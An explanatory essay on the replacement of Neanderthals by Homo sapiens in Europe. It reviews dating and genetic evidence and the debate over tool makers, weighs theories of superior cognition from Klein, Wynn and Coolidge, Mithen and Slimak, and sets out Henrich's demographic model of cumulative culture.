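# Why Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals: superior cognition or other advantages

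## Neanderthals, Homo sapiens and the replacement in Europe

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Homo sapiens, our own species, evolved in Africa and settled permanently in Europe only a few thousand years before the last Neanderthals died. Archaeologists call this change the replacement of the Neanderthals, meaning that Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate population and Homo sapiens came to occupy their range, whatever the cause.

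Specialists still disagree about whether Homo sapiens had some inherited mental advantage over the Neanderthals, and about whether one population can replace another without its members being more intelligent. Early researchers thought the cause of the replacement was obvious. Quarry workers found the bones that gave the Neanderthals their name in Germany's Neander Valley in 1856, and the first popular picture of Neanderthals was of a stooping brute. Specialists have since abandoned that picture. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* recounts that it owed much to a flawed reconstruction of one skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, that of an old man with an arthritic spine.

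### Two populations with a common ancestor

The two lineages separated at least half a million years ago. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, dates the split to between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago, while the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) gives about 500,000. By Reich's account, people of the Homo sapiens lineage later interbred with the ancestors of Neanderthals, some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. About 5% of Neanderthal ancestry comes from that interbreeding, as do the Neanderthal Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA (a small separate genome that mothers pass on). *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) dates the interbreeding to about 200,000 years ago.

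Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026), and their range reached east to the Altai Mountains of Siberia. They were shorter and sturdier than Homo sapiens, with larger faces. Their skulls were longer and lower than ours, but their brains were about as large, so brain size alone cannot show that Homo sapiens had superior cognition.

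Neanderthals and Homo sapiens both lived by hunting and gathering in small, mobile groups. Beyond that, it is hard to generalize about how Neanderthals lived. The Neanderthals found in two Belgian caves, Spy and Goyet, came from genetically similar populations. At Spy, the bones lay in anatomical order, which suggests burial, though some archaeologists doubt it. At Goyet, someone had cut and broken the bones, apparently to eat the dead. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that the Spy people foraged locally and that the Goyet people came from elsewhere.

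### Who lived where, and when

Homo sapiens had left Africa long before the replacement. *Hominin Variability and Evolutionary Relationships at Guattari Cave* (2026) gives dates of between 120,000 and 92,000 years ago for Homo sapiens remains at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel. Tens of thousands of years later, the region's inhabitants were Neanderthals. Nobody has shown whether they drove Homo sapiens out or moved into uninhabited land. Either way, the presence of Homo sapiens did not always cause Neanderthals to disappear.

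The earliest claimed presence of Homo sapiens in western Europe is at Grotte Mandrin, in the Rhône valley. In *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France*, Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues (2022) attribute a child's milk tooth there to Homo sapiens. Its layer dates to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago and lies between layers with Neanderthal remains. In *The three waves* (2023), Slimak adds that at most one year separates the Neanderthal stay from the arrival of Homo sapiens. Much of this claim depends on one tooth that nobody has dated directly or identified by its DNA. If it is right, these Homo sapiens left no successors, because the record of France shows only Neanderthals for some 12,000 years afterwards.

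The evidence is much firmer at Ranis, a cave site in central Germany. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, identified 13 fragments of human bone there, several of them by analysing proteins because the pieces had no recognisable shape. They tested 11 for mitochondrial DNA, and all belonged to Homo sapiens. The two layers with stone tools date to 47,500–45,770 and 46,820–43,260 years ago, at 95% probability. These people made short visits to the cave, which carnivores otherwise used. In the coldest phase, the local climate was 7 to 15 °C colder than today.

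Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, analysed the genomes of six people from Ranis and one from Zlatý kůň, a Czech site 230 kilometres away. The Zlatý kůň individual was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the people at Ranis. Their population numbered only hundreds per generation, did not found later European populations and has no descendants today. This group of Homo sapiens therefore died out in Europe while Neanderthals still lived in the west. An explanation that gives Homo sapiens a constant advantage has to allow for such failures.

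The lasting settlement of Europe by Homo sapiens began around 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. In France and northern Spain, archaeologists identify it by the Protoaurignacian, a stone tool tradition of blades and bladelets. The Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian, an earlier blade tradition that most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals, at every site where both occur.

Archaeologists almost never find the first or the last member of a population, so the oldest and youngest finds understate how long it lasted. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens*, tried to correct for this. Optimal linear estimation, a method from palaeontology and conservation science, uses the spacing of the known dates near one end of a record to estimate how far the true end lies beyond them. For France and northern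 Spain, they estimated that the Protoaurignacian began 42,653 to 42,269 years ago. From ten directly dated Neanderthal fossils, four French and six Belgian, they estimated that Neanderthals disappeared from the region 40,870 to 40,457 years ago. The model gives about a 5% chance that Neanderthals survived past a date between 39,700 and 38,800 years ago, depending on how it treats the dating errors.

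Some archaeologists think that Neanderthals survived longer in Iberia. Zilhão, Davis and colleagues (2010) argued in *Pego do Diabo (Loures, Portugal)* that they persisted south of the Ebro river for several millennia after they disappeared from the rest of Europe, and Live Science still places a last cluster in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago. Most recent work dates their disappearance to 40,000 years ago. Unusually young radiocarbon dates are the most likely to be wrong.

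### How long they overlapped

The standard estimate, from a team led by Thomas Higham, is that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe as a whole for up to 5,400 years. The University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014) describes the team's work, which produced about 200 new radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain. Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions. Later finds have lengthened the estimated overlap for the continent.

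| Area | Estimated overlap | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2,600–5,400 years | University of Oxford: dated sites, before the work at Ranis |
| Europe | at least 5,000 years | Sümer and colleagues: includes the earliest Homo sapiens fossils |
| Europe | about 14,000 years | Djakovic and colleagues: only if the Mandrin claim holds |
| France and northern Spain | 1,400–2,200 years | Djakovic and colleagues: Protoaurignacian against Neanderthal fossils |
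| France and northern Spain | 2,400–2,900 years | Djakovic and colleagues: Protoaurignacian against Châtelperronian tools |

Regional estimates of the overlap matter more for the cause than continental ones, because two populations can share a continent for millennia and never meet. Higham told Live Science that in some areas Homo sapiens seems to have arrived after Neanderthals had left. Even the shortest regional estimate, though, is nearly fifty generations, which would be slow for a conquest. Djakovic and colleagues leave open whether the two populations had any direct contact in the region.

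### Why dates near 45,000 years are fragile

Radiocarbon dating measures how much carbon-14 is left in a bone. Half of it decays every 5,730 years, so after 45,000 years about 0.4% remains. If 1% of the carbon in a sample is modern, from glue, soil or handling, it contributes more carbon-14 than the bone does, and a 45,000-year-old bone appears to be about 35,000 years old. Even 0.1% modern carbon makes the bone appear more than 1,500 years too young.

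Contamination with modern carbon always makes a bone look too young, which can make Neanderthals appear to have survived later than they did. Laboratories can now remove much of this carbon, and *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* notes that several key European sites came out older when researchers dated them again. For example, *Neandertal Demise* (2014) listed Neanderthal remains from Vindija cave in Croatia at about 38,000 years old, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues put the best-studied individual from the cave at about 45,000. They also warn that contamination may have affected some of the youngest dates among their own Belgian and French samples.

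Contamination is hard to remove from some fossils. Animal glue on the Zlatý kůň skull made its radiocarbon date unreliable, so Sümer and colleagues had to work out its age from its DNA, including its kinship with the people at Ranis. Laboratories can also isolate a single amino acid from a glue-soaked bone and date only that, but *Back to the future* (2023), a paper on dating methods, rates the technique's resolution as too low for debates about the disappearance of Neanderthals.

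Radiocarbon dating has a second problem, which cleaning the samples doesn't fix. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so laboratories have to use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon years into calendar years. Between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, carbon-14 production rose steeply, probably because the Earth's magnetic field was weakening. As a result, radiocarbon ages from this period change almost twice as fast as calendar ages, and two bones that differ by 2,000 radiocarbon years may be only about 1,000 calendar years apart. Curves from before 2020 missed this. On the current curve, the replacement was shorter and slightly earlier, which is a reason for caution with dates that still rely on the older curves.

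The dates are still imprecise. The Saint-Césaire individual from France, one of the latest directly dated Neanderthals, lived between 42,206 and 39,960 years ago. That range is longer than the lowest estimate of how long Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped in the region.

### Why tools do not identify their makers

Human bones from this period are rare but stone tools are common, so archaeologists rely largely on tools to work out who lived where. In Europe they link the Mousterian, a long-lived tradition based mainly on flakes, to Neanderthals, though early Homo sapiens in the Levant made similar tools. They link the Aurignacian, with its blades and bladelets, to Homo sapiens. Several shorter-lived traditions fall between the two, and archaeologists dispute who made them.

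Ranis is the clearest example of the risk in using the style of tools to identify who made them. Its tools belong to the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician, a tradition of leaf-shaped and blade points found across northwestern and central Europe. Some archaeologists had attributed this tradition to Neanderthals, partly because its points resembled older tools. The DNA from Ranis points to Homo sapiens, so other sites of the same tradition may also have to be reattributed to them.

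The Châtelperronian could also turn out to be the work of Homo sapiens, though at present the case for Neanderthals is better. Excavators found Neanderthal remains in Châtelperronian layers at Saint-Césaire and the Grotte du Renne in Arcy-sur-Cure. Djakovic and colleagues regard Neanderthal makers as the simplest reading because no other human remains had come from such layers. Critics doubt that the bones and the tools belong together. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues now mention a bone attributed to Homo sapiens from the same layer at Arcy-sur-Cure as one of the Neanderthals in their study. If Homo sapiens made the Châtelperronian, the longest regional overlap in the table does not measure an overlap between the two species.

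In Italy, archaeologists disagree about who made the Uluzzian tools. Some attribute them to Homo sapiens because of teeth found at the Grotta del Cavallo. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* (2015) rejected the link between the teeth and the tools. It argued instead that Neanderthals must have made any tools older than about 41,400 years, because Homo sapiens had not yet reached Europe. Finds at Ranis have since disproved that premise, but the doubts about the layers at Cavallo remain, and it is still unclear who made the tools.

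Researchers can misidentify bones as well. *Direct radiocarbon dating and genetic analyses on the purported Neanderthal mandible* describes a jaw from Riparo Mezzena in northern Italy that researchers had taken for a Neanderthal's. DNA showed that it belonged to Homo sapiens.

### Interbreeding, extinction and absorption

Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA. The Max Planck Society puts the share at 1–2% of the genome, while Sümer and colleagues put it at 2–3%.

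Geneticists date the mixing from the length of the Neanderthal segments. A child of a Neanderthal and a Homo sapiens parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and recombination cuts them into shorter pieces in each later generation. Long segments therefore mean recent mixing. The segment lengths in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes indicate that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before those people lived. Sümer and colleagues assumed 29 years per generation, added the radiocarbon date of one Ranis man, and dated the mixing to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and found one extended period of mixing, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Both teams trace nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people to one shared episode.

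Homo sapiens and Neanderthals interbred again later. All 13 Homo sapiens genomes from Eurasia that are older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of them come from people who had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. This later interbreeding left little or no trace in people today. Researchers have not yet found evidence of a recent Homo sapiens ancestor in any late Neanderthal genome.

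The Neanderthals' disappearance can be called extinction, because they no longer exist as a population, but also absorption, or assimilation as some archaeologists call it, because part of their genome survives in another population. The surviving share may understate how much mixing took place, because natural selection quickly removed Neanderthal DNA from large stretches of the genome. But the dates limit what absorption can explain. The mixing that left Neanderthal DNA in living people was over by about 43,500 years ago and probably took place mostly outside northwestern Europe. Neanderthals lived on in Belgium and France for some 3,000 years more, and the DNA of people today holds little information about how those last groups disappeared.

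### Three questions and four explanations

Arguments about the replacement often run three questions together. What ended the Neanderthals? How did the two populations differ? And was the difference inherited?

Superior cognition here means an inherited advantage in individuals' mental abilities, as distinct from anything they had learned. Suppose archaeologists proved that Homo sapiens hunted with better weapons. The weapons alone would not show that a Neanderthal child raised among Homo sapiens could not have learned to make them, which is what a claim of superior cognition requires. Nor would they show that better hunting changed births and deaths enough to end the Neanderthals. To show that superior cognition caused the replacement, researchers would have to establish that the two groups differed, that the difference came from inherited ability, and that it had a large enough effect on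 births and deaths.

Four explanations are in play:

- Superior cognition: members of Homo sapiens inherited better mental abilities than Neanderthals, either in general or in some specific respect such as language or planning, and outcompeted them as a result.
- Accumulated culture: individuals in the two populations had similar abilities, but Homo sapiens had learned from earlier generations a larger stock of techniques, which no one person could have invented alone.
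- Larger and better connected groups: Homo sapiens had more people, and more movement of people, information and goods between groups, and so could recover from losses that finished off small Neanderthal groups.
- No advantage at all: Neanderthals were so few that chance, a harsh climate or a steady inflow of migrants could have ended them even if the two populations were equal in every respect.

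The first three explanations can all be true, and a small inherited difference might explain the larger groups or the richer culture. But if the fourth is right and Neanderthals were likely to disappear in any case, their disappearance is not evidence that Homo sapiens had an advantage, though it may have had one.

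## The case for superior cognition

Researchers can't test Neanderthals' intelligence directly, so those who think that Homo sapiens had better minds have to argue from stone tools, bones and campsites. In *The expert Neandertal mind*, the archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge (2004) say that the two populations had much the same technology when Homo sapiens arrived in Europe: stone tools, projectiles, fire and shelter. Better equipment therefore can't explain why one of them prospered. Yet Neanderthals lived near Homo sapiens for thousands of years without ever fully adopting their way of life, which is unusual for neighbouring human cultures. Wynn and Coolidge infer that the two populations differed in their capacity for culture, and so in their minds.

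This argument was stronger in 2004 than it is now. Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped for less time in any one region than across Europe as a whole, and they may seldom have met. If so, they had little chance to copy each other, whatever their abilities.

### Klein's late change in the brain

The Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein attributes the difference to a single change in how the brain was organised, which he argues took place in Africa about 50,000 years ago and gave people the ability to innovate. He suspects that rapid, fully grammatical speech was the key to it. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, listed behaviours that in his view appeared together between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago: shaping bone, ivory and shell into standard tools, making undeniable art, fishing, and carrying good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres. Anatomy and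 behaviour had both changed slowly until then, but afterwards behaviour changed faster and faster while anatomy stayed much the same.

Klein argues that innovation led to replacement by improving hunting and gathering, which supported more people and put less strain on their bodies. Neanderthals were heavily muscled, often broke bones and seldom lived past 40, and Klein thinks they used strength for tasks that later people managed with better technique. A lighter body needs less food, so the same territory could feed more people, who could then shut Neanderthals out of the resources they depended on. Klein himself saw that the early Homo sapiens at Qafzeh in Israel were a problem for this explanation, because they were also lightly built but their tools were no better than those of Neanderthals.

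Evidence of modern behaviour well before 50,000 years ago, or among Neanderthals, would count against Klein's argument, and he named a candidate for each. At Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, excavators found barbed bone points and signs of fishing in deposits dated to between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. If those dates are right, he wrote, modern behaviour and modern anatomy may have appeared together. The other candidate is the Châtelperronian, with its bone tools, pendants and hut floors at the Grotte du Renne. Klein accepted that Neanderthals made it, but he had "no compelling answer" to why people who could imitate Homo sapiens that well did not do so more widely. The recent doubts about who made the Châtelperronian would help his case.

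The genetic evidence has been less supportive. Klein later linked the change to a variant of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, but the same variant was then found in Neanderthal DNA, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*.

### Working memory, a spear and a trap

Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, make the narrower proposal that a mutation between 130,000 and 60,000 years ago affected either working memory in general or the part that stores speech sounds. Working memory is the amount of information that a person can hold in attention and work on at the same time. Psychologists measure it with tasks such as the reading-span test, in which someone has to remember the last word of each sentence in a series while reading the rest. Working memory supports executive functions, such as planning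 ahead, resisting habit and changing course when a plan fails.

Wynn and Coolidge think that Neanderthals relied on expertise, which draws on long-term memory, and that they were as good at it as we are. A chess master, for example, can glance at a board, look away and set it up again, because over years of practice the master has memorized thousands of positions under cues such as the name of an opening. Expertise takes about ten years to acquire and works only in its own field, but within that field it is fast and flexible.

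Making a stone-tipped spear shows how much a person can do through expertise. In the Levallois technique, the maker prepares a block of stone so that a flake of the intended form comes off it. He first shapes two faces, one to strike and a flatter one to take the flake from, then prepares the exact spot to hit and strikes it. At each stage, an experienced maker recognises the state of the stone and recalls what to do about it. Archaeologists refitted the pieces of one such block from Maastricht-Belvédère in the Netherlands and found that its maker had struck nine Levallois flakes in seven phases, switching between methods as the block shrank. To finish a spear, the maker also needs a shaft and something to fix the point to it.

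Some archaeologists already see evidence of working memory at this stage. *An Experimental Investigation of the Functional Hypothesis and Evolutionary Advantage* points out that the maker has to gather wood, stone and binding material, prepare each one, and assemble them later. Wynn and Coolidge (2008) argue that expertise alone can produce such a spear, so archaeologists should assume nothing more. In any case, spears do not distinguish the two populations, because fixing stone tools to handles was a normal part of technology in both Neanderthal Europe and Africa at the time, according to *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San*.

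A hunter who sets a snare on a game trail instead can't rely on the animal's behaviour to prompt the next step, because the animal isn't there. The hunter has to picture where it will pass, build something that brings no immediate return, leave it alone, come back, and work out what to change if the snare is empty. The hunter must keep all this in mind despite nearer and easier distractions. Wynn and Coolidge think a mind that had only expertise couldn't have managed trapping, or planning at a distance generally.

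A trap shows that someone was once able to invent it, but it is weaker evidence of the abilities of the people who went on using it. Once the snare had been invented, a child could learn to set one from a parent by practice, just as children learned to make spears.

Many Neanderthal skeletons have healed upper-body fractures, which Wynn and Coolidge attribute to fighting large animals at close range. Remote traps and more elaborate weapons would have made hunting safer and more productive. Wynn and Coolidge do not estimate how many deaths this would have prevented, so the link between planning and population growth is plausible but unquantified.

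What would count against the theory is a Neanderthal trap, food store or other product of long-range planning. Wynn and Coolidge (2007), in *Did a Small but Significant Enhancement in Working-memory Capacity Power the Evolution*, listed the kinds of evidence that they think require enhanced working memory, with the earliest cases that meet their strict standard:

| Evidence | Why it needs more than expertise | Earliest accepted case |
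|---|---|---|
| Settling oceanic islands | Group planning for things that may go wrong | Buka, east of New Guinea: 28,000 years ago |
| Food storage | Acting now for a later need; restraint | Russian Plain: 20,000 years ago |
| Managed hunting and gathering | Group planning; restraint | Reindeer hunting in Europe: 20,000 years ago |
| Weapons that take long preparation | Acting now for a later need | Magdalenian harpoons, Europe: 17,000 years ago |
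| Calculating devices | Reasoning by analogy | Iberia: 14,000 years ago |
| Traps and similar structures | Acting at a distance; group planning | Europe: 10,000 years ago |

Every case in the table dates from more than 10,000 years after the replacement, so by this standard the Homo sapiens who replaced the Neanderthals had not shown enhanced working memory either. Wooden snares would rarely survive, so either species could have made them without leaving evidence.

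Wynn and Coolidge acknowledge the problem. In 2008 they accepted somewhat earlier evidence, chiefly an ivory figure of a lion-headed man found at Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany. They dated it to 32,000 years ago, which still left a gap of 8,000 years after Homo sapiens reached central Europe. Later work has dated the figure to about 40,000 years ago, which narrows the gap for this one object.

Wynn and Coolidge offer two explanations for the gap. New techniques and customs may have taken a long time to develop, or the genes for better working memory may still have been rare when Homo sapiens arrived. Genes can spread that slowly. Wynn and Coolidge cite the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that a gene giving its carriers 1% more offspring takes 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, to go from 0.1% of a population to 99.9%. But if few of the newcomers had the genes, better working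 memory can hardly have been the reason they replaced the Neanderthals. This was less of a problem in 2008, because Wynn and Coolidge believed that the last Neanderthals had died less than 30,000 years ago, which left more time for the genes to spread. The revised dates put the extinction too early for that.

### Mithen on language and separate kinds of thought

Steven Mithen, an archaeologist at the University of Reading, argued in his 1996 book *The Prehistory of the Mind* that Neanderthals had good but separate intelligences for dealing with people, tools and the natural world. Homo sapiens could combine them, an ability he calls cognitive fluidity. According to Wynn and Coolidge's summary, Mithen attributes this ability to a reorganisation of the brain between about 100,000 and 30,000 years ago, with no increase in size.

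On this view, a Neanderthal might know all about reindeer habits and stoneworking but never design a weapon specifically for reindeer. Specialised weapons would have brought in more food. Ornaments, which use technical skill to send a social message, would have helped people recognise allies and maintain ties with distant groups. Mithen also supposed that Neanderthals laughed less, since some humour depends on mixing things that do not belong together.

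In *The Language Puzzle* (2024), Mithen attributes these connections to language. He accepts that Neanderthals had words but doubts that they used metaphor, which applies an idea from one subject to another. Wynn and Coolidge proposed similar limits, based on memory. Being able to hold more speech sounds in memory would permit longer sentences, with clauses inside other clauses, and they speculated in 2004 that Neanderthals rarely if ever spoke about the future or about what might happen. If so, Neanderthal groups would have found it hard to agree on a backup plan.

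A Neanderthal ornament older than any contact with Homo sapiens would count against the cognitive fluidity hypothesis, and some archaeologists say they have found such ornaments. The claim about metaphor is much harder to test, because it is hard to think of an archaeological find that would settle it.

### Slimak on standardised and individual tools

Ludovic Slimak, who leads the excavations at Grotte Mandrin, bases his contrast between Homo sapiens and Neanderthals on their tools. He argues in *The Naked Neanderthal* that Homo sapiens worked to a pattern, so a thousand blades from one site look much alike, while Neanderthals made each piece individually to suit the stone in hand. He thinks Neanderthals had a different sort of mind, more creative and less inclined to conform, but he does not rank it below ours, so his argument fits the label "superior cognition" only loosely.

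Slimak argues that uniformity helped Homo sapiens replace the Neanderthals by making them more efficient. People who all make the same well-tried weapon can equip a whole group, and people who follow shared norms can act together in large numbers. But people can learn to work to a pattern, and Slimak would need some reason to think that Neanderthals could not.

A large set of Neanderthal tools as uniform as those of Homo sapiens would be evidence against Slimak's view, and tools made with the Levallois technique come close. Wynn and Coolidge quote the archaeologist Philip Van Peer, who interprets the repeated preparation of Levallois blocks as "a desire for standardized morphological control" over a few flakes. At Slimak's own site, Mandrin, the layer he attributes to Homo sapiens contains many small, regular stone points. Any advantage these standardised tools gave their makers was not enough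 for them to leave successors there.

### Three versions of the claim

"Superior cognition" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The broadest claim is that Homo sapiens had higher general intelligence and so did better at nearly everything that takes thought. This claim is the hardest to reconcile with the record. Wynn and Coolidge reject a dramatic difference because Neanderthals held their own against Homo sapiens for thousands of years and may have outcompeted them in the Levant. A review in American Scientist criticises a later book by Klein and Blake Edgar for repeatedly inferring greater intelligence from bigger brains without naming the new behaviour that intelligence produced.

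Another version is that Neanderthals lacked one faculty, such as the ability to innovate (Klein) or cognitive fluidity (Mithen). This version has the merit that a single sound case of Neanderthals showing that faculty would refute it, which is why archaeologists argue so fiercely over individual beads and pigments.

The most modest version of the case is that the two populations differed slightly in average cognitive ability. Suppose the average Neanderthal had less working memory than the average Homo sapiens, by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). If working memory were normally distributed with the same spread in both populations, a randomly chosen Neanderthal would still have more of it than a randomly chosen Homo sapiens about 44% of the time. No single find could establish or refute such a small difference.

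Wynn and Coolidge move between all three. They call the difference small, which suggests a difference in averages. But they also write that Neanderthals could solve problems only through expertise, which amounts to saying that Neanderthals lacked a faculty. They cite a correlation of 0.90 between working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which comes close to a claim about general intelligence.

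Their genetic argument also has a gap. It relies on twin studies, one of which put the heritability of planning and related functions at 77%. But heritability measures how much genes account for differences between individuals within one population, so it can't show that two populations differ, or that any difference between them is inherited. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Working memory and the evolution of modern thinking* notes that among living people, working memory varies within populations but not between them.

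### The objection from early Homo sapiens

All four theories have trouble explaining early Homo sapiens. Project Syndicate's *Did humans invent modernity* argues that if our species' biology brought a large mental advantage, complex technology, ornaments and art should appear at African sites between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, along with the first modern-looking skulls.

Klein himself gives the evidence against this. The Africans of 100,000 to 60,000 years ago made few types of tool, and those types varied little between places or over time. They used mostly local stone, rarely if ever shaped bone, did not fish, and lived in very sparse populations. Except at Katanda, he found their behaviour very similar to that of Neanderthals. Africans and Neanderthals even shared the Levallois technique, which the Denisovans of Asia (a sister population of the Neanderthals) also used, as Hawks notes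 in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*.

These people also did not spread permanently. Wynn and Coolidge treat the change from Homo sapiens to Neanderthals in the Levant as a first encounter, which Homo sapiens lost. They reason that the minds of Homo sapiens must have changed before the second encounter, because their anatomy was the same but the outcome was different. But tens of thousands of years passed between the two encounters, and population sizes, techniques and climate could also have changed in that time.

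Klein replies that the early people were "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern". In his view, their skulls were like ours, but their brains were not organised like ours until about 50,000 years ago. This would explain the similar tools and why Homo sapiens stayed mostly in Africa for so long.

Brains had reached their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so the change Klein proposes must have been purely internal, and he concedes that fossil skulls can hardly reveal it. The main evidence for the change is therefore the new behaviour it is meant to explain, which makes the argument circular. Klein answers that a cultural explanation is even more circular, because it doesn't say why society or technology changed so suddenly. This is a fair point if the change was sudden, but the Katanda points and the 75,000-year-old beads from Blombos cave in South Africa suggest that modern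 behaviour built up slowly.

The reply also limits the advantage to those Homo sapiens who lived after the change. Since all living people have the ability, it must have reached everyone's ancestors, including those of southern African peoples whose lineages had begun to separate from the rest well over 100,000 years ago. Klein accepted that reaching Australia, across 80 to 100 kilometres of open sea, took an essentially modern mind, yet some dates put people there 60,000 years ago, before his change.

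The reply also does not explain the later failures. On Klein's dates, the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň should have had fully modern brains, yet they died out before the Neanderthals did. If Klein's change did happen, it did not guarantee that a population would survive, let alone replace another.

Wynn and Coolidge also consider an earlier date, suggesting that better working memory may have evolved together with modern anatomy, more than 150,000 years ago. Innovations would have been rare at first and then more frequent as each built on the last, so the similarity between early Homo sapiens and Neanderthal tools would not count against a cognitive difference. But if so, the people who failed to hold the Levant had the same inherited ability as the people who later settled Europe, and that ability alone can't explain why only the later expansion lasted.

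## The case for social learning and accumulated culture

The Homo sapiens who settled Europe permanently may have differed from those who failed to stay in the Levant only in what they had learned. Hunter-gatherers get most of their knowledge through social learning, which means watching, imitating or being taught by other people. Culture becomes cumulative when each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds a few of its own.

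The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows that foragers made in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools (four of which had no other use), four kinds of wood and six other materials. Details such as how to straighten a gnarled shaft are hard to work out, and a small error spoils the arrow. Even the most gifted child who grew up where nobody made such arrows would have been very unlikely to invent one. So if one population has better equipment than another, the reason may be that its children had better experts to copy. Henrich argues that the skill of those experts depends largely on the size of the population.

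### How numbers affect skill

Henrich's model follows one skill through the generations. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than the expert, but occasionally someone ends up better through a lucky mistake or by discovering an improvement. The next generation then copies that person.

Henrich describes copying with two numbers, α and β. The most common result is a skill α units below the expert's, so α is large for skills that are hard to copy. The spread of the results is β, which is small if learners make the same mistakes and large if they make very different ones. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long tail on the high side. Because of that tail, the average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β, slightly less than α.

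In a population whose skills follow this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N ahead of the mean (ln is the natural logarithm). The best person in a large population is therefore further ahead than the best person in a small one. The next generation starts from the expert's level and loses α − 0.577β in copying. The change in average skill per generation is the expert's lead minus that loss:

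Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when the best learner's lead over the average equals the average learner's loss, which happens when the number of learners, N, is e^(α/β − 0.577). If α = 7 and β = 1, the average learner loses 6.42 units, and it takes about 616 learners for the best of them to be 6.42 units ahead of the average. With more learners than that, average skill rises from one generation to the next, and with fewer it falls.

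| Learners (N) | Change per generation, α = 7 | Change per generation, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 300 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

Individuals in the small populations are as able as those in the large ones, since α and β are the same throughout each column, but the small populations have fewer learners who might get a lucky result. With α = 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert, so the chance that at least one does is 97% among 4,000 learners and 9% among 100.

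Harder skills need many more people to sustain them. Increasing α from 7 to 8 raises the threshold from 616 to about 1,674. If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easier skill in the table keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one starts to decline. Henrich therefore expects a population that becomes small or isolated to lose its most difficult techniques and keep its simple ones.

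The equation sets no lower limit on skill, so Henrich has to add that people whose skill is declining eventually switch to something easier to copy. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, think this is only one of several things people might do. A group that has become worse at fishing with nets could practise more, live with a smaller catch, eat something else or trade. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that some tools do not get gradually worse. A bow, for example, is useless once nobody can make a bowstring, however well people shape the bow itself.

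### Whom people copy

Henrich assumed that people copy the best person available, though he knew they do not always do so. He thought the assumption cautious, because a population that loses skill even when everyone can find the best expert should lose more when they cannot. But the link between population size and skill depends partly on this assumption. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) reports simulations of other ways of learning. Population size made no difference when learners copied the most common behaviour, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random. Vaesen and colleagues later found that population size had no effect when children learned only from the parent of their own sex, which several field studies suggest is the main way people learn in small-scale societies.

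Henrich and colleagues answer that these are extreme cases. Suppose people copy the best expert only some of the time, in a proportion p, and otherwise copy their parents. In Henrich's equation, p then multiplies the whole right-hand side, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays where it was. (This assumes that children on average match their parents. If they fell short of them too, the threshold would be somewhat higher.)

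They also read the field studies differently. The Aka, foragers of central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reports that boys learned to hunt from great elephant hunters and to heal from prestigious shamans. People in the Congo Basin likewise tend to name a parent as their teacher, yet when one researcher compared adults' food taboos with those of their parents, the taboos did not match. Children seem to learn the basics at home and later copy somebody better, if they know such a person. Henrich and colleagues have the stronger case here, because the model requires only that people give some weight to skill when they choose whom to copy, and it would be odd if they gave it none.

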